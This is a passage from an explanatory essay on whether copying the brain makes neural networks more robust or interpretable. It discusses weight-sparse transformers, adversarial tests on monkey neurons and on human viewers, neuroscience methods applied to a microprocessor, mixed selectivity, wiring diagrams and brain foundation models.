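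These problems remained in 2026. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) still treats finding an understandable way to describe ordinary models' weights as an unsolved problem. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026) is one of the newer attempts to extract circuits from a model by breaking up its weights. It cites a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott whose title calls the whole effort a "misguided quest". That judgement seems too harsh, because a partial explanation can still reveal a fault. But nobody can yet fully explain why a leading model produced an answer.

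### Sparse weights without the brain

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) have tried to build a transformer that is readable from the start, which makes their work a good comparison for the brain-inspired designs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they force most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron has only a few connections. This differs from sparse activity, where a neuron may have thousands of connections but is usually inactive.

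To measure readability, Gao and colleagues chose simple tasks and removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on each one. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task. One task was to close a string of text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can follow every step and predict what would happen if a neuron were missing.

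Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well. Gao and colleagues also tested the model with only the circuit removed. Performance dropped severely, so the model was using the parts they had found. Kosowski and colleagues made neither check on the currency synapse.

At a given size, a model with more zero weights is easier to read but worse at predicting text. Making the whole model larger eases this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability, because today's chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers. Dragon Hatchling looks better on this point, since it performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers at up to 800 million weights.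 But there is much less evidence that it is readable, so it is too early to say that it offers a better trade-off.

A sparse model could be used to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate between a sparse model's activity and that of an existing ordinary model. If the translation is accurate, people can study a circuit in the sparse model and then test the same change in the ordinary one. This would avoid having to replace today's models, but it again raises the question of whether the sparse model works in the same way as the ordinary one.

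*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides further evidence that zero weights make a network easier to understand. It tests whether people can explain single weights in two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one trained on simple stories, and two ordinary language models, Pythia-70m and one also trained on simple stories. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had understandable roles, a far larger share than in the ordinary ones. In an ordinary model, one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

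These results suggest that sparsity can make a network more readable without Hebbian synapses or brain-like maps. Gao and colleagues also found that models with sparser weights had sparser activity, so an engineer can get both properties by restricting only the weights. Brains may not be a good model of readability, since many of their neurons respond to mixtures of things.

Neuroscience deserves some credit for the idea of sparse coding. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a system trained to represent natural images with few active units develops edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex (V1). Sparse autoencoders use much the same principle, but engineers can now apply it without making the rest of a network more like a brain.

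Researchers could test whether Dragon Hatchling's other features make it easier to interpret by training a transformer with the same number of neurons, the same share of them active and no negative activity. They would then ask people to describe what randomly sampled neurons and connections in both models do, and check the descriptions against new text. If the descriptions were more accurate for Dragon Hatchling, its synapses would be contributing something that sparsity alone does not.

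## Whether brains themselves are robust and readable

Copying the brain can only transfer properties that brains have. Few people doubt that children learn efficiently from data, since they learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. It is less clear that brains resist adversarial examples, because the strongest attacks require knowing a network's weights, and nobody knows the equivalent for a brain. It is also unclear whether a person could understand a brain's workings, even with a recording of every neuron.

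### Attacking neurons in a monkey

DiCarlo's group at MIT found a way to test neurons almost as harshly as engineers test networks. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to a picture that would most disturb neurons in IT, the late visual area that represents objects. They measured the size of a change as

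ε = √(sum of the squared changes to every pixel's red, green and blue values)

where each value runs from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white gives √3, or about 1.73. An ε of 1, spread evenly over a picture 224 pixels square, changes each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level.

If a neuron's response to picture x is r(x), its sensitivity at that picture is

sensitivity = largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ÷ σ

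where δ is any change no larger than ε, and σ is how much the response usually varies from one picture to another. The researchers averaged this over many pictures. They calculated the same quantity for single units in networks.

Nobody can calculate which change to a picture would most disturb a real neuron's response, so the researchers approximated the neurons by fitting an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 21 recording sites in one monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They used this model to design pictures that should disturb each site and showed each one to the monkey for a tenth of a second. They then retrained the model on the responses and designed better pictures for the next day. From the second day to the sixth, the disturbance at ε = 1 grew 2.7-fold.

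The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained units may be larger, because the researchers could search directly for the changes that most affected the networks but had to rely on an imperfect copy of the neurons to find such changes for them.

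The attacks could also change what a neuron appeared to represent. One site normally responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, but a change of 2.5 to a picture of a dog made the site respond as strongly as it did to a gauge. The average change needed was 4.0. At ε = 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for the kinds of picture that normally produced their strongest responses, yet the altered pictures usually looked nothing like those kinds.

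Twenty-one sites in one animal are a small sample, and an electrode can pick up several neurons at once, but every site was vulnerable. The result weakens the case for training networks on IT recordings to make them robust, since adversarial training already produces units as robust as the neurons on this measure.

### How sensitive neurons can serve a robust animal

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why monkeys still seem to see so reliably. Monkeys may recognise objects less robustly than people assume, or their brains may correct errors by combining signals from many inferior temporal (IT) neurons, perhaps in a later area.

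In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is no paradox. They assume that the monkey still saw a dog, which would mean that the brain does not rely on a few neurons to identify one. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that a later area averages the responses of N neurons, and that the pixel pattern that most disturbs each neuron is unrelated (in mathematical terms, orthogonal) to the others. An attacker who spends the whole of ε on one neuron moves its response by 1. To move the average as far as possible, the attacker has to divide the change among all N patterns, and then

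movement of the average = 1 ÷ √N

With 100 neurons, the average moves by only 0.1. A real switch from a dog to a gauge can move many neurons together, so the change still shows in the average. Nobody has shown that IT neurons are this independent, but averaging can help even if they are only partly independent.

If this is the explanation, the useful thing to copy is how the brain combines its neurons' responses. The experiments that train a network on IT recordings copy the responses but let the network learn its own way of combining them, so they may miss the source of the monkey's robustness. Lonnqvist and colleagues also warn that recordings from a small group of neurons may miss much of a code spread over a whole area, and they recommend larger recordings and more tests of behaviour. The monkey in this experiment only had to keep its eyes still, so its behaviour could not show whether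 the altered pictures fooled it.

### Adversarial pictures and people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested people on pictures altered to fool ten neural networks at once. They expected pictures that fooled many networks to be more likely to fool the human brain too. They first blurred the networks' input to mimic the eye's loss of detail away from the centre. The changes were large for adversarial examples, at 32 of the 256 brightness levels, but people with time to look could still name the object.

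The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, the experimenters turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The upside-down pattern disturbed the picture by the same amount but hardly affected networks. The table shows how many people did worse on the adversarial pictures than on each alternative.

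| Choice | People tested | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than on the flipped control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, after the experimenters had altered it so that a network would classify it as a dog. People chose the network's answer more often than chance would predict, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

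*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial pictures raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control, in an experiment that appears to use the 2018 data. Some of this increase may have come from changes that hid useful details, because even with unlimited time people made more mistakes on cats and dogs (13.5 per cent against 8.9).

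The newer experiments used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and no time limit. In one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards another category. They had to say which looked more like a cat. Across three similar experiments, people agreed with the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With changes of 2 brightness levels, people in the 390-person experiment agreed 52 per cent of the time, while a network not used to design the pictures agreed 85.3 per cent of the time.

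Adversarial pictures can bias people, but the smallest changes, of 2 levels, altered about one choice in fifty. On the measure used in the monkey experiment, a change of 2 levels over a whole picture is at most 3.5, close to the 4.0 that overturned the preferences of IT neurons. The comparison is rough because the two attacks had different targets, but it fits the idea that behaviour can be steadier than single neurons.

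People and networks agree even less on other kinds of adversarial image. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

All these experiments used pictures designed to fool networks, so they do not show how well people would resist pictures designed to fool human brains. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether feedback between brain areas, which takes longer than a brief glimpse allows, makes people truly robust, or whether people are as vulnerable as networks, but to other changes that nobody knows how to find.

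Even if people are truly robust, anatomy may not be the cause. Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that could explain why networks are easier to fool: poorer training data, training for a single task, no explicit model of three-dimensional objects, and little feedback. Only the last clearly concerns wiring, and they cite evidence that larger training sets make networks harder to fool. When they asked people to choose between pictures altered by a convolutional network and by a transformer, people more often picked the transformer's version as closer to the target category, although the convolutional design was inspired much more by the visual cortex.

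### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The case for readability is weaker. Neuroscientists often say they need more data, and Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether unlimited data would be enough. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, which engineers understand completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for example) and stores the result. If the methods work, they should produce a similar description.

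Jonas and Kording used a simulation to track the state of every wire and all of the roughly 3,500 transistors while the chip started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then imitated a lesion study, in which a neuroscientist infers what a brain area does from what an animal can no longer do without it. They jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

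| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were *Donkey Kong* transistors. Each transistor belongs to a general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers. Suppose that *Donkey Kong* has to carry a digit while starting up and the other two games do not. Jamming a transistor that handles the carry would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, even though other games might need it later. The lesion correctly shows that the game depends on the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

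Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it. The chip's activity, averaged over a region, had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were side effects of its calculations. One method correctly identified the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but this left the researchers a long way from explaining how the chip works.

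Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain. Unlike the chip, which a small team designed over a few years, brains work in parallel and can often compensate for damage. The experiment also covered only a few seconds of each game, with nobody playing. But the chip should otherwise have been easier to study, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts.

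Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can do something close to this with artificial networks. Gao and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits in their sparse transformer one simple task at a time.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Brains are also hard to read because many neurons respond to a combination of things, such as a particular picture under a particular rule. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) traces the term to research on the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules.

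Such neurons can help an animal switch between rules. Suppose that a monkey has to look left for picture A and right for picture B, except when a signal reverses the rule:

| Picture | Rule | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| A (0) | Normal (0) | Left (0) |
| B (1) | Normal (0) | Right (1) |
| A (0) | Reversed (1) | Right (1) |
| B (1) | Reversed (1) | Left (0) |

If one neuron signals the picture and another the rule, a later neuron that adds up their signals cannot get all four cases right. Its total is

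total = a × picture + b × rule + c

and it should be positive for right and negative for left. Adding the totals for the two "right" rows gives a + b + 2c. Adding the two "left" rows also gives a + b + 2c, and one number cannot be both positive and negative. A third neuron that is active only for picture B under the reversed rule solves the problem, because

direction = picture + rule − 2 × (picture × rule)

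gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. The combination neuron makes it possible to learn the new rule by changing a few connections at the output.

A 2013 experiment found signs of this in monkeys that had to remember pictures. The researchers could still read each aspect of the task from the activity of the whole group of neurons after removing every neuron's separate response to that aspect. When the monkeys made mistakes, the group's activity varied in fewer independent directions. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) suggests that combinations may also help the brain send reliable information through unreliable neurons.

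Mixed selectivity also makes it hard to say what a single neuron represents. "Picture B under the reversed rule" is a clear label when there are only two pictures and two rules. But when each neuron mixes dozens of variables in its own proportions, there may be no short description of any neuron. This resembles superposition in artificial networks. If mixed selectivity is part of what makes brains flexible, copying it faithfully would make a network harder to interpret, while giving each unit a single job might make the network less flexible.

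It is unclear how common strong mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited amounts in two areas involved in complex tasks. Some neurons are fairly easy to describe, such as V1 neurons that respond to edges at a certain angle. But the gauge neuron in the MIT experiment also had a clear label, and a small change to a picture of a dog was enough to make that label wrong.

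### What wiring diagrams explain

If single neurons are hard to interpret, their connections might explain more. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. The diagram helped them trace the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch, and they confirmed the circuit by destroying neurons with a laser. Four decades later, nobody can predict most of the worm's behaviour from the diagram, even though the worm has so few neurons.

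One reason is that the diagram shows which neurons connect but not what each connection does. Worm neurons also release chemicals that act on neurons they do not touch. In 2023, researchers at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The signals often spread differently than expected from the wiring.

Newer maps cover much larger brains. In 2024, an international project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation built from this map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. Another group built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and set its unknown parameters by training it to detect motion. Its units then responded much as the real neurons do. This is probably the best evidence that wiring can make a network more readable,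 because each unit corresponds to a known type of cell. But the researchers needed to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was wired.

A map published in 2025 covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, where researchers had also recorded the activity of many neurons. It showed that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to one another. This rule helps describe how the cortex is built, but it does not explain how a mouse recognises an object.

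Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram of their chip, and they stress its value, because nobody could have built the simulation without it. A program that grouped the transistors by their connections found several apparent types, some of which matched real functions. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not come close to explaining how the chip works.

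### Access to every unit

Supporters of brain-like networks can reply that an artificial copy may be readable even if the original is not. Neuroscientists record only a small sample of neurons, cannot rerun the same moment and can rarely change one connection without disturbing others. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, repeat the same run and change a single connection as often as they like. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes altering AI models and studying the results, as biologists do with worms and flies. One method she discusses is brain-tuning, which trains a language model to bring its representations closer to recorded brain activity.

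This is a good reason to study networks, but it applies equally to networks that are not inspired by the brain. Anyone can record and alter every unit of an ordinary transformer. Access was also not enough for Jonas and Kording, whose chip was as much a "glass box" as the networks that Hasson and colleagues describe. They lacked a theory of what to look for. They point out that if they had known the chip contained circuits for adding, they could have searched for them.

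Neuroscience can supply methods and concepts for interpreting networks, even those that don't resemble a brain. For example, researchers who remove parts of a network are doing a lesion study, and work on mixed selectivity suggests reading groups of units together instead of expecting each one to have a meaning. The chip experiment suggests testing such methods first on systems whose workings are already known.

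### Models that predict the brain

Neuroscience now faces the same problem, because several groups are building foundation models of the brain, which are large networks trained on recordings from many people or animals. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that these models can predict new patterns of activity, movements or responses to things an animal sees or hears. In March 2026, Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced one that predicts human brain responses. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) describes a plan to collect data over five years and train another model on it, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful.

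On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, lead author of the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they discuss whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body. The magazine reports that teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in such models.

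The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald that "you can't explain one black box with another black box" (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026). She and Thomas Serre examined the question at length in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025). The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* similarly argues that AI models can predict but cannot yet explain, and that people still have to compress the data into ideas they can teach and apply elsewhere.

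In a 2025 experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits very well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. It had learned to continue the orbits without learning the simple rule behind them, which would have let it handle a new kind of problem.

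Better tests can expose some of these gaps. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* describes models that seemed to predict neurons' activity equally well. Differences appeared when researchers used each model to design pictures that should make a monkey's neurons fire at chosen rates. Controlling neurons is a harder test than predicting their activity, but it still doesn't explain what they do. Guo and colleagues drove IT neurons well beyond their usual rates with pictures that gave no clear idea of what the neurons represent.

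An accurate model of a brain would be valuable even if nobody understood it, because researchers could use it to run experiments that would be impossible or unethical on a person. Much like Jonas and Kording's simulation of the chip, the model would let researchers inspect every part, but they would still need to work out what the parts do.
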